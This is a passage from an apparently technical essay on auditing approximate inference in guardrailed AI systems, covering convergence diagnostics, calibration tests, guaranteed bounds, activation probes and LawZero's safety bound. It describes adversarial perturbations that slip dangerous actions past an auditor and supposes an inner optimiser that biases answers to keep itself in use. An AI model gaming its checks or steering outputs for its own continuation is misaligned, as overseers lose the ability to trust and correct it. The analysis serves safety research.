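Newer versions of R-hat show in more detail how walks disagree. In *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022), Moins, Arbel and colleagues compute the statistic separately at different quantiles, which exposes some problems that other versions miss. They still call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem". In *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026), Gu, Lakatos and Hamis compute R-hat for every pair of walks and link the pairs that agree. Two linked groups suggest two modes, but a walk with no links may have found its own mode or may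 have failed. If eight walks are scattered at random over four equally likely modes, on average about one will be alone in its mode. If all the walks are linked, the graph doesn't show whether they have explored everything or are all in the same mode.

A better statistic is also unlikely to solve the problem in general. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, proved that testing for convergence is intractable under standard assumptions, whatever diagnostic one uses. This holds even when the diagnostic receives the walk's complete rule and a correct upper limit on its mixing time, and only has to distinguish a walk that is close to its long-run distribution after t steps from one that is still far away after several times t.

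A simple random walk shows why convergence is hard to check. At each step, the walk jumps to a random setting of the variables in a formula φ, unless its current setting satisfies φ, in which case it stays put with probability 0.999 and jumps otherwise. If φ has no solution, the walk converges in one step from any starting point. If φ has a solution and the walk starts there, it will still be there after 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time. A diagnostic that could always tell whether the walk converges quickly from every starting point could therefore decide whether any given formula has a solution.

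Bhatnagar and colleagues showed that when the diagnostic needs to consider only one given starting point, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether two sampling programs produce similar or very different outputs. Computer scientists believe that the latter problem has no polynomial-time solution either. Like the other hardness theorems, this result leaves some walks easy to check, including those with a proven mixing time.

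### The Pareto-k check for variational inference

Variational inference produces a single distribution q, so there are no walks to compare. Its score, the evidence lower bound, doesn't show how good the fit is, because nobody knows how far the bound lies below log P(evidence). Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed a test based on importance weights:

1. Draw many settings z of the causes from q.
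2. Divide the prior times the likelihood of each setting by q(z).
3. Fit a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest of these ratios, and report its shape parameter k.

If q were the exact posterior, every ratio would be the same. If q gives too little probability to some region, the few draws that land there have very large ratios. For positive k, the chance that a ratio exceeds t falls roughly as t^(−1/k). When k is 0.5, ratios a hundred times larger are ten thousand times rarer. When k is 1, they are only a hundred times rarer, and a few draws can dominate any estimate. *Bernstein Flows for Flexible Posteriors in Variational Bayes* (2022) gives the usual interpretation that k below 0.5 is good and k between 0.5 and 0.7 is imperfect but usable.

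The test works well on the two connected tanks. For the approximation that treated their pressures as independent, k approaches 0.95 as the number of draws grows. This value equals the correlation between the pressures and is far above the threshold.

However, k can be low even when q is far from the posterior. If q is too wide, the ratios have an upper limit, which keeps k low. Weighting can correct a distribution that is too wide, so a low k supports the weighted answer rather than q itself. But k can also be low when q misses a mode, which weighting can't recover. Similarly, the network that never proposed rain had a sample efficiency of 100 per cent.

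The check has a mixed record. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) applies it separately to many parts of a model to find which parts need a better approximation. But *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates the distances of exploding stars, found the check ineffective for judging its approximations. It also cites evidence that the check becomes less reliable as the number of unknowns grows.

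### Simulation-based calibration

An inference network can answer thousands of questions in the time a random walk takes to answer one, so its developers can examine its record. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a procedure that works for any algorithm that produces samples:

1. Draw a value of the unknown quantity from the prior.
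2. Run the model to simulate an observation.
3. Give the algorithm only the observation, and draw L samples from its answer.
4. Record the rank of the true value, meaning the number of samples that lie below it.

Given the observation, the true value is a draw from the exact posterior. If the algorithm is exact, its samples come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to L among them. After many repetitions, the histogram of ranks should be flat.

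The table gives the expected histogram for 1,000 simulations with three samples each. The unknown is the pressure in one of the tanks, and we assume the observations move the centre of its posterior but leave its variance at 1.

| Algorithm's answer | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Too narrow (variance 0.0975) | 399 | 101 | 101 | 399 |
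| Too wide (variance 4) | 173 | 327 | 327 | 173 |
| Prior, whatever the evidence | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

When the computed posterior is too narrow, the true value often lies outside the range of the samples, which makes the histogram U-shaped. A posterior that is too wide produces a hump in the middle.

The last row is a problem because an algorithm that ignores the evidence and always returns the prior gets a perfect histogram, since the true value also came from the prior. Suppose an action injures someone in 0.5 per cent of cases. A warning alarm rings in 90 per cent of those cases and in one per cent of the others. When the alarm rings, the exact probability of injury is 0.0045/0.01445, or about 31 per cent. A network that ignores the alarm gives 0.5 per cent every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because injuries follow in 0.5 per cent of the cases where it gives that figure, but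 it lets the machine act while the alarm is ringing.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed how to repair this weakness by ranking a quantity that depends on the data, usually the likelihood of the observation, as well as the unknown quantity. If an algorithm just returns the prior, the true causes tend to explain the observation better than the algorithm's draws do, so their likelihood ranks too high and the histogram is no longer flat. In a test with three data points, a handful of simulations exposed such an algorithm.

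Smaller errors are harder to find. When the algorithm ignored one data point out of three, the likelihood of the whole data set revealed the error after about 20 simulations. When it ignored one point out of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000. The likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error fairly quickly, but a developer would have to think to check that point. Modrák and colleagues prove that for any error, some data-dependent quantity would reveal it. However, the quantity they construct is the ratio of the exact posterior to the computed one, which can't be calculated without already knowing the exact posterior.

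Even with a well-chosen quantity, the procedure tests an average over simulated observations, and Talts and colleagues say that it offers no guarantee for any single observation. Suppose an algorithm is exact except on one observation in a thousand, where its samples always lie above the true value. With 99 samples per simulation, rank 0 should occur 1 per cent of the time but occurs 1.1 per cent of the time. Distinguishing these rates reliably takes about 90,000 simulations. If the faulty observation occurs once in a million simulations, detecting the error takes about 90 billion.

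### Overconfidence in practice

A related test measures *coverage*. A 95 per cent credible region is a range of values to which the computed posterior assigns 95 per cent probability. If the algorithm is exact, these regions contain the true value in 95 per cent of simulated cases. If they contain it less often, the algorithm is overconfident.

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) measured coverage for methods that need only a simulator and no formula for the likelihood. They tested amortized networks, networks trained for a single observation, and older methods that keep the simulations most similar to the real data. The seven test problems included queues, epidemics, predators and prey, particle collisions and merging black holes. Training used 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

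Every method Hermans and colleagues tested was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, but running many did not always remove it. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently gave better coverage than a typical single network, though the average was sometimes overconfident too. They inferred at most three unknowns in each problem, and expected similar or worse behaviour in larger problems.

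The study also found that amortized inference is more practical to test. Evaluating an amortized method took about 200 processor-days. Evaluating one that starts again for each observation took about 2,800, even with only 300 observations per setting instead of at least 5,000. Coverage results for methods that start again also apply to the training procedure rather than to the particular network that will answer the real question.

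*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits these results and argues that, because perfect approximations are unattainable, researchers should focus on avoiding overconfidence. In science, wrongly excluding a true hypothesis does more damage than failing to exclude a false one. Avoiding overconfidence is mostly the right aim for a guardrail too, but the alarm example is an exception. The network that returned the prior was not overconfident by the standard of coverage, yet it understated the risk by a factor of 60 in the cases that mattered.

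### Gaps that training leaves behind

A trained network can fall back on the prior even when its code has no bugs. Many inference networks have two parts, one that condenses the observation into a short summary and one that turns the summary into a posterior. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* how training can get stuck. If a piece of the summary carries no information about some unknown, the second part learns to ignore it. Changing that piece then no longer affects the loss, so training gives the first part almost no signal for improving it. The network ends up returning something close to the prior for that unknown.

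In two of their artificial problems, this gap persisted even with 100,000 training simulations. In a model of human decisions with seven unknowns, the estimates for two of them stayed almost as spread out as the prior for thousands of training steps. To fix this, the researchers added a loss that trains part of the summary to predict the average value of each unknown. This removed the gap in the artificial problems and improved results on three of the four realistic ones, but brought no consistent improvement on the fourth, which concerned gut microbes in mice.

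Olischläger and colleagues also propose a test for such gaps. It uses a correlation to measure how well the summary predicts the combination of unknowns that it predicts worst. In a problem about how galaxies bend light, this correlation was 0.61 or 0.73 before the remedy, depending on the type of network, and at least 0.87 afterwards. The most informative version of the test compares the summary with posterior averages from a trusted but slow method such as MCMC, so it can be used only on problems where that method still works.

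Another 2026 study found severe overconfidence in neural networks tested on the kind of data they had trained on. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) trained two types of network to estimate 20 coefficients from 10 to 30 data points. The true coefficients always came from a fixed list of 5, 10 or 50 possible sets. The table shows how often the networks' 95 per cent intervals contained the truth.

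| Number of possibilities | Deep Sets (simpler network) | Set Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 31.5% | 62.3% |

A coverage test would reveal this failure at once, because it affects typical cases. The sharp drop in reliability between 10 possibilities and 50 is still discouraging for general-purpose AI.

### When the world differs from the simulator

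The same study tested the networks with skewed noise and noise with several peaks. Coverage stayed between 95 and 99 per cent, but in the worst case the Set Transformer's squared error was about twice its level with ordinary noise. Shreshtth and colleagues attribute the Set Transformer's high coverage partly to unusually wide predictions, so high coverage may not mean that the network detected the change.

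A network is much more reliable under a change that its simulator includes. In *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, Huang, Lee and He (2026) studied clinical trials that add data from earlier patients to a small new trial. They trained a network on simulated pairs of trials that differed in many ways. When outcomes differed strongly between the earlier and new patients, the best of three conventional methods was off by 0.66 on average, and its 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value. The network was off by 0.13 on average, and its intervals always contained the true value. When outcomes were similar, the conventional methods often did better.

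Huang and colleagues say that their network can't reliably handle differences outside the range of its simulator. Suppose a pressure gauge sticks at 50, a reading that the model almost never produces. A long enough MCMC run would find the model's posterior for that reading, and the answer would be wrong only because the model is wrong. A network has never trained on such a reading, so in addition to the model's error, its answer may be far from the model's posterior.

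R-hat and Pareto-k can still help detect the inference error because they apply to the actual reading. Simulation-based calibration can't, because it uses only readings the model generates. Talts and colleagues recommend checking the model separately by simulating new data from the posterior and comparing them with the real data. Huang and colleagues suggest checking whether the observation looks unusual before trusting the network. That makes it easy to spot a gauge stuck at 50, but not one stuck at an ordinary value.

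### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Roger Grosse and colleagues developed in the mid-2010s, measures inference error by estimating P(evidence) from below and from above. The lower estimate is the average weight from ordinary importance sampling. This average tends to be too low when a run misses a mode, and the chance that it is at least ten times too high is at most 10 per cent.

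The upper estimate requires an exact sample from the posterior. Nobody has one for real data, but for simulated data, the causes that generated the observation are one. Replacing one of the network's proposals with those causes gives an average that tends to be too high, and the chance that it is ten times too low is again at most 10 per cent.

For the wet lawn, suppose a network proposes each of the two rainy worlds only once in a million draws. On a simulated day when it rained and the sprinkler was off, 1,000 proposals will almost certainly all be "sprinkler only", and their average weight, which estimates the probability of a wet lawn, is 0.24. The true world has weight 0.14/0.000001 = 140,000, so adding it to the proposals raises the average to about 140. That is impossible for a probability, but the gap between the two estimates shows that the proposals missed a plausible world. On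 wet days without rain there is no gap. Since it rains on 45 per cent of wet days, a few simulated wet days are enough to expose the fault.

In large models, a single jump from proposals to posterior gives very loose estimates, so the full method moves between the prior and the posterior in many small steps. This takes a lot of computation, because every simulated observation needs a long run in each direction. The average gap between the logarithms of the two estimates is an upper bound on how far the samples' distribution is from the posterior. Cremer and colleagues used bounds of this kind to check their measurements of the amortization gap.

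This is stronger evidence than a flat histogram, because an algorithm that returns the prior fails. But it is still an average over simulated data. Developers can make the simulations resemble the real problem by starting from causes inferred from real data, although any mode that the first inference missed will also be missing from the test.

### Guaranteed bounds for probabilistic programs

A machine can also bound the posterior for the actual observation by keeping track of the worlds it hasn't examined. Suppose it examines the lawn's four worlds one at a time. The remaining worlds might all fit the evidence or all contradict it, and they might all include rain or all exclude it.

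| Worlds examined | Prior probability left | Bounds on P(rain given wet) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Rain only, sprinkler only | 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.76 |
| These and the dry world | 0.06 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
| All four | 0 | 0.45 |

These bounds are certain to hold even if the machine has missed a mode, because the prior probability of any region it hasn't examined stays in the remainder and keeps the bounds apart.

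Raven Beutner, Luke Ong and Fabian Zaiser extended this idea in 2022 to programs with continuous quantities and recursion. Their tool, GuBPI, splits each random choice into intervals and runs the program on intervals instead of single numbers. For each combination of intervals, it computes ranges for the result and the weight, then adds these up into upper and lower bounds on the posterior.

One example is a program of about ten lines. A lost pedestrian starts up to three kilometres from home and walks back and forth at random until reaching it, and the program infers the starting point from the total distance walked. The number of steps has no limit, which causes problems for some standard samplers. The bounds proved that one popular MCMC method gave a wrong answer, the kind of error an auditor most needs to find.

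The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the program. If a program makes ten continuous choices and the tool splits each into ten intervals, there are ten billion combinations. GuBPI avoids some of this work, but its published examples are short programs from the research literature. In 2025 Zaiser, Andrzej Murawski and Ong published a method for discrete programs with loops. The method can also bound how fast probability falls as values become more extreme, but its examples are small as well.

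Improbable evidence makes tight bounds harder to obtain. An observation may have a probability of one in a trillion under the model simply because it is detailed. To prove that the posterior probability of injury is below one per cent, the machine must then show that the worlds it hasn't examined contribute less than one part in a hundred trillion. Unless it examines them all, it must prove that they fit the evidence badly. Jaakkola and Jordan's variational bounds did this for QMR-DT by using its special structure, but even those bounds were often too wide to be useful.

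### Rare, high-stakes events

The tests can detect different errors, and only some check the case in which the machine is about to act.

| Test | Examines the actual case | Answer too narrow | Missing mode | Evidence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Yes | If the walks disagree | If some walks find it and others don't | No |
| Pareto-k | Yes | Usually | If a draw lands in it | No, but weighting can correct it |
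| Simulation-based calibration | No | Yes, on average | If the error is common in simulations | Only with data-dependent quantities |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | No | Yes, on average | If the error is common in simulations | Yes, on average |
| Guaranteed bounds | Yes | If the bounds are tight | If the bounds are tight | If the bounds are tight |

All of these tests are weakest for rare events. R-hat and Pareto-k depend on samples, and a thousand samples will probably miss an event with a probability of one in ten thousand. Tests on simulated data work only if the dangerous situation comes up in the simulations. If an algorithm passes n simulated cases without a serious error, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million cases. A network that needs 8 milliseconds per case,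 like the one for clinical trials, can finish them in under seven hours. A random walk that takes a minute per case would need almost six years. Even a rate that low offers little protection against an agent that searches for the guardrail's mistakes.

Developers need far fewer tests if they know which situations to simulate. In the alarm example, ordinary calibration never exposes the network that ignores the alarm. But if the developers look only at simulated cases in which the alarm rings, ten cases will include at least one injury 98 per cent of the time, whereas the network's answers imply a chance of about 5 per cent. This works because somebody suspected that the alarm mattered. Only guaranteed bounds protect against a dangerous combination of facts that nobody has thought of, and in a large model they will often be too wide for the machine to act.

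## Does an opaque inference engine cancel the benefit of a readable model?

When tests can't rule out a rare error, an auditor may want to inspect the inference engine. If the engine is a large neural network, inspecting it doesn't help much, and well-founded AI may only have moved the black box from the machine's knowledge to its reasoning. But the readable model still defines the right answer to every question, a standard that developers of ordinary language models lack.

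### Model, computation and reasons

An auditor might want to know what the machine assumes about the world, how it calculates, or why it gave a particular answer. A system can be clear about one of these and obscure about the others.

| System | Can a person read the model? | Can a person follow the computation? | Can a person see the reasons for one answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet lawn, summed exactly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
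| QMR-DT with a long MCMC run | Yes | Each step, but not the whole run | Partly, from the sampled diseases |
| QMR-DT with an inference network | Yes | No | Only if the system also supplies an explanation |
| Trained circuit with half a million hidden states | No | Each step, but not the whole pass | No |
| Large language model | No | No | Only from its own written account, which may be inaccurate |

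MCMC is less transparent than it sounds, since reading a run of a billion steps at one step per second would take 32 years. An auditor doesn't have to read them, because the proof that MCMC converges to the posterior covers the whole run. The multiplications inside a neural network are just as simple as MCMC steps, but nobody has a theorem that connects them to the posterior. The main difference between the two computations is therefore what people can prove about them. That difference shrinks when the machine has a deadline, because the convergence proof seldom shows how many steps are enough.

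The model can also be obscure. Suppose a learning algorithm produces a Bayesian network with a million variables named X1, X2 and so on. An auditor could inspect every table in it and learn that X4071 makes X88 more likely, but not what either variable refers to. Such a model has a precise mathematical meaning but no stated connection to the world, so it is hardly better than a neural network for Russell's purposes.

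Bengio hopes to avoid this by training the network to prefer theories that people can translate into natural language and back with little error. If a whole theory is hard to translate, at least its concepts should have names. Bengio also expects a preference for short theories to favour readable ones, because a few statements in familiar terms take few bits to encode. That seems only partly right, since a compressed file is shorter than the original text but people can't read it.

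### Small changes that mislead the network

A machine that acts on whatever its inference network returns also has that network's weaknesses. One well-known weakness is that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can completely change its output.

Suppose a tank bursts if its pressure exceeds 2. The pressure has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a gauge adds normal noise with variance 1. After a reading of x, the exact posterior has mean x/2 and variance 0.5. An inference network gives the right answer at a reading of 3.0, but its estimate of the mean drops sharply between 3.0 and 3.1.

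| Gauge reading | Exact mean | Exact chance of a burst | Network's mean | Network's chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.50 | 24% | 1.50 | 24% |
| 3.1 | 1.55 | 26% | −0.50 | 0.02% |

Anyone who can raise the reading by 0.1 can get a dangerous action past the auditor's one per cent limit. The exact posterior doesn't have this weakness, because changing the reading by 0.1 moves its mean by only 0.05.

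Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, searched for weak spots of this kind. They trained networks on 100,000 simulations for each of six test problems, which included epidemics, predators and prey, and the electrical activity of a nerve cell. For each of 10,000 new observations, they looked for the change, within a fixed size limit, that maximised the KL divergence between the network's answers before and after. In every problem except a simple linear one, the targeted change moved the answer several orders of magnitude further than random noise of the same size did.

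Even the correct posterior should change a little when the observation changes, so Gloeckler and colleagues checked whether the networks were wrong. They drew causes from each altered posterior and simulated new data from them. The simulated data matched neither the original observation nor the altered one. In one case, the recording of a nerve cell showed a single spike, and the simulations showed two. For some problems they also ran MCMC on the altered data, which confirmed that the network's answer was poor. The changes that caused errors in one network differed widely from those that caused errors in another network trained on the same simulator, which also suggests that the problem was in the engine rather than the model. The epidemic problem was a partial exception, because the altered data included a late rise in infections that the simulator couldn't produce, so the model no longer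 fitted either.

The same attack worked on a more realistic simulator, which models a circuit of three neurons in a crab's stomach and has 31 unknown quantities. Training used 750,000 simulations.

To defend against these attacks, one can penalise the network during training if small changes in the readings change its answer too much. For a small change δ in a single reading, the KL divergence between the old and new answers is about δ²/2 times the *Fisher information*. In the tank example, the Fisher information is the squared slope of the mean divided by the variance. This is 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5 for the exact posterior, but 20²/0.5 = 800 for the network between 3.0 and 3.1. Adding the Fisher information to the training loss made the networks in the study much more resistant to these attacks.

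But the penalty made training take about four times as long, and the resulting posteriors were often too wide. The bias remains even with unlimited training data, because some exact posteriors change quickly, as when a smoke alarm starts to ring. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) presents a training method meant to make networks more robust without this loss of accuracy. Averaging several networks or adding noise to the training data barely helped. This seems to conflict with Dax and colleagues' explanation for the robustness of their gravitational-wave network, which they attributed partly to noisy training data. The design of the network's first layer may have mattered more.

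Replacing the inference network with a readable method such as MCMC gives little protection if the model is itself an opaque neural network. In a Bayesian neural network, inference finds a posterior over the network's own parameters. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found that such networks are highly vulnerable to attack, even when the inference uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that is often treated as the standard of accuracy.

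Checking the proposals against a readable model protects against the attack, which succeeds only if the machine acts on the network's answer without checking it. At a reading of 3.1, the network proposes pressures around −0.5, while pressures around 1.55 are most probable under the model. The sample efficiency calculated from the importance weights would be about 0.02 per cent, so 10,000 proposals would be worth about two independent samples, and the guardrail should abstain.

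Good approximate inference often involves searching for explanations, so training might also produce a network containing a component that runs its own search, which researchers call an *inner optimiser*. A search needs a criterion for success, and training tests that criterion only through the answers it leads to. Suppose the criterion were "answers that keep this network in use". On the training examples, the best way to stay in use is to be accurate, so the loss would be the same as if the criterion were accuracy. This inner optimiser would be more dangerous than a weak spot in the tank network, because it could produce errors that help keep the network in use.

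### A right answer to compare with

Even when the inference engine is opaque, a readable model helps investigators work out whether the model or the engine caused a failure. If a diagnostic system missed a disease, they can multiply the prior by the likelihood for the missed explanation and for the one the system chose. If the scores are 0.06 and 0.24, the missed explanation was a quarter as probable as the chosen one, and a sound engine would have reported it, so the fault lies in the engine. If the missed explanation's score is practically zero, the fault lies in the model. The comparison doesn't require the normalising sum, so it works even when inference is intractable, but someone must first identify the missed explanation.

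The developer of a language model can't do this, because no exact posterior for natural language exists to compare with. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) therefore tested small Transformers (under three million parameters) on artificial problems whose posteriors they could calculate. In one problem, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. After seeing 17 pairs, an exact reasoner gives each of the three remaining outputs a probability of one third. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible rules, and training used new ones throughout, so the network could not have memorised them.

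The network's uncertainty was wrong by only 0.003 bits on average, and its KL divergence from the exact answer was 0.0008 nats on inputs it had not seen before. A divergence that small can still leave the probability of some event wrong by two percentage points, so it doesn't show that the network meets an auditor's one per cent limit.

Another problem used hidden Markov models, which are chains whose states are unseen. The network was given the rules of a new chain at the start of each sequence and then had to keep updating its beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues trained it on sequences of 20 symbols and tested it on longer ones. They also trained a version whose last two layers lacked attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer draw on earlier parts of its input.

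| Length of sequence | Average error, full network (bits) | Average error, no attention in last two layers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20, as in training | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

At the training length, both networks would pass any reasonable test. At 50 symbols, the full network was still usable, and the other was close to useless. Agarwal and colleagues take the full network's smooth decline as a sign that it had learned a general procedure for updating beliefs. The two networks had learned different things, which barely showed on short sequences, so an auditor would have reason to want to see inside them. But the researchers found the difference by comparing the networks with the exact posterior, which gave them a standard even at lengths the networks hadn't been trained on.

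*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also notes that the theory of an ideal Bayesian learner describes what a network should compute but doesn't predict how a trained network will generalise to sequences it has never seen.

A network may also have learned the wrong prior. If it trains on a limited number of tasks, it can behave as though no others exist, or it can generalise to the wider family they came from. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) describes a way to find out which it does. The method has the network continue its own data many times, uses these continuations to work out the prior and posterior it is implicitly using, and compares them with the exact results for both cases. An auditor could use such a method to detect that an inference network had replaced the model's prior with its own.

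Exact inference takes little computation in all these problems. The chain of hidden states has low treewidth, and computing the posterior after 17 pairs takes one division. The results show that networks can learn tractable inference very well. On an intractable problem, nobody can measure the network's errors this way, because there is no exact posterior to compare against.

### Finding beliefs in a network's activations

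Some researchers have found a network's beliefs by examining its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Suppose a source repeatedly emits a 0, a 1, and then a random bit. An observer who starts listening at an unknown point has to work out where the source is in the cycle.

| Heard so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
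|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three middle columns show the observer's *belief state*, the posterior over the hidden position. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before the first symbol and after "1, 0", but the belief states differ, and so do the predictions for later symbols. A network that stored only its prediction for the next symbol would lose this difference.

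In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers to predict the next symbol from sources like this one. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations chosen by regression to match the exact belief state. For one source, the possible belief states form a fractal in a triangle. The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64 activations. It vanished when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, so the fit alone had not produced it.

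A second source had 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). Shai and colleagues found these beliefs only after combining the activations of all layers, because the final layer had discarded some of the distinctions. The network's method also differs somewhat from Bayes' rule applied one symbol at a time. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the attention mechanism modifies the ideal updates.

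Larger models do something similar without special training. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these sources for the study, so the language models had probably not seen them before. Probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Predictions stayed about as good when the researchers replaced the relevant part of the activations with one that encoded the right belief. Substituting an unrelated belief made predictions much worse, so the language models use this information. However, the researchers chose sources that the models could predict well, so the result may not extend to harder ones.

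One of the larger models typically predicted about as accurately as a simple predictor that looks at only the last three to five symbols. In most cases, a readout trained on the activations did better than the model's output. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the output only imperfectly reflects the information inside the model.

In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues studied networks that predict two agents reacting to each other. If the agents start independent and the observer sees everything that passes between them, the observer's beliefs about one agent stay independent of its beliefs about the other. Suppose each agent has ten internal states and one of them chooses between two actions. A joint belief then needs 199 numbers (10 × 10 × 2 − 1), while separate beliefs need only 28 (9 + 19). The trained networks kept the separate beliefs in separate parts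 of their activations, and probes recovered them almost perfectly.

The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. In their main experiment, this closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's old prediction and the correct new one. An auditor would value this ability to change one belief and see what follows. But not every process they tried allowed it, and the separation between beliefs about different agents can break down when the observer sees only a summary of what the agents do. In most models for well-founded AI, beliefs about different variables are not separate either. For example, seeing wet grass makes rain and the sprinkler dependent, and a medical model can make hundreds of diseases dependent on one another.

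A more basic obstacle to auditing with probes is that fitting one requires the exact belief state for thousands of inputs. Researchers can compute it for a source with three hidden states, but for an intractable model they would need the answers the network was supposed to supply. They could fit a probe on easy cases and apply it to hard ones, but only by assuming that the network represents its beliefs the same way in both.

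### LawZero's safety bound

In LawZero's July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a network that steers the world towards a harmful outcome. Their argument doesn't require anyone to see how the network works.

They first define danger by its effects. A designer specifies a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A network is *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that always declines to answer. The paper then sorts all possible networks into narrow bands according to their training loss and proves that, at every step of training,

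P(network is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band when the parameters are random, as they are before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction in any band. After training, the fraction of dangerous networks in each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the fraction over all the bands together. For example, if at most one network in a million is dangerous in each band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 100, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous network is at most one in 10,000.

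The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a network for the effects of its predictions. A published forecast of a bank run, for example, can cause the run it predicts. If developers chose between saved versions of a forecasting network by their accuracy after release, they might favour a version whose forecasts make depositors easier to predict. LawZero's design forbids this. The network trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after release affects the choice of version. Bengio and colleagues say that approximation errors may call for caution, but "they do not, by themselves, reintroduce a reward signal for steering the world". On this view, an undertrained network makes mistakes, but nothing in its training favours harmful mistakes over harmless ones.

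That seems right about the training signal, but an inner optimiser could still arise because searching lowers the loss. According to the paper, the source of the errors doesn't matter. To cause a harm that is hard to bring about, a network would have to make many mistakes that fit together, and such patterns should be rare among networks with the same loss.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 damaging replies to each of them. If the chance of each error is one per cent and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They say that this calculation is only a heuristic and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

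The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, though, because a network answers every query with the same parameters. Suppose it has a one per cent chance of missing the hypothesis that a certain style of reassurance makes vulnerable people worse. If it misses that hypothesis, it will approve all 10,000 replies, so there is about a one per cent chance that all 10,000 errors occur together. The errors can therefore form a consistent pattern without any hidden goal.

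The paper sets aside honest mistakes only if they are uncoordinated, but a missing mode is an honest mistake that produces coordinated errors. A network with this blind spot can meet the paper's definition of dangerous, so the theorem still covers it, but R may be nearer to one in a hundred than to zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. In the earlier importance-sampling example, the blind spot hid a ten per cent risk of injury but raised the average loss by only about 0.001 nats.

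C matters just as much. The paper assumes that it is finite and offers reasons to expect it to be small, mainly the lack of any reward for steering. Training could still favour dangerous networks by accident if they share some property that makes them easier to reach. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether gradients or other quantities available to the training algorithm can predict which networks are dangerous.

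The paper's argument also holds only if the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. Even if each answer is acceptable on its own, the combined risk may not be. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, together they raise the log-odds by 10, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2 per cent. The designer must check or assume that risk won't build up this way.

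Nobody can currently compute C or R directly. Adversarial testing could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it. The theorem replaces the need to read the network with the need to obtain two numbers, which is about as hard. It is still useful because researchers now know what they would have to measure, and an auditor can check the training code for violations of the ban on rewarding consequences.

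### Explanation traces and latent knowledge

A system can give reasons for each answer instead of explaining the whole network. LawZero's design can return an *explanation trace*, which contains the facts that its Explainer suggested and the probabilities behind the answer.

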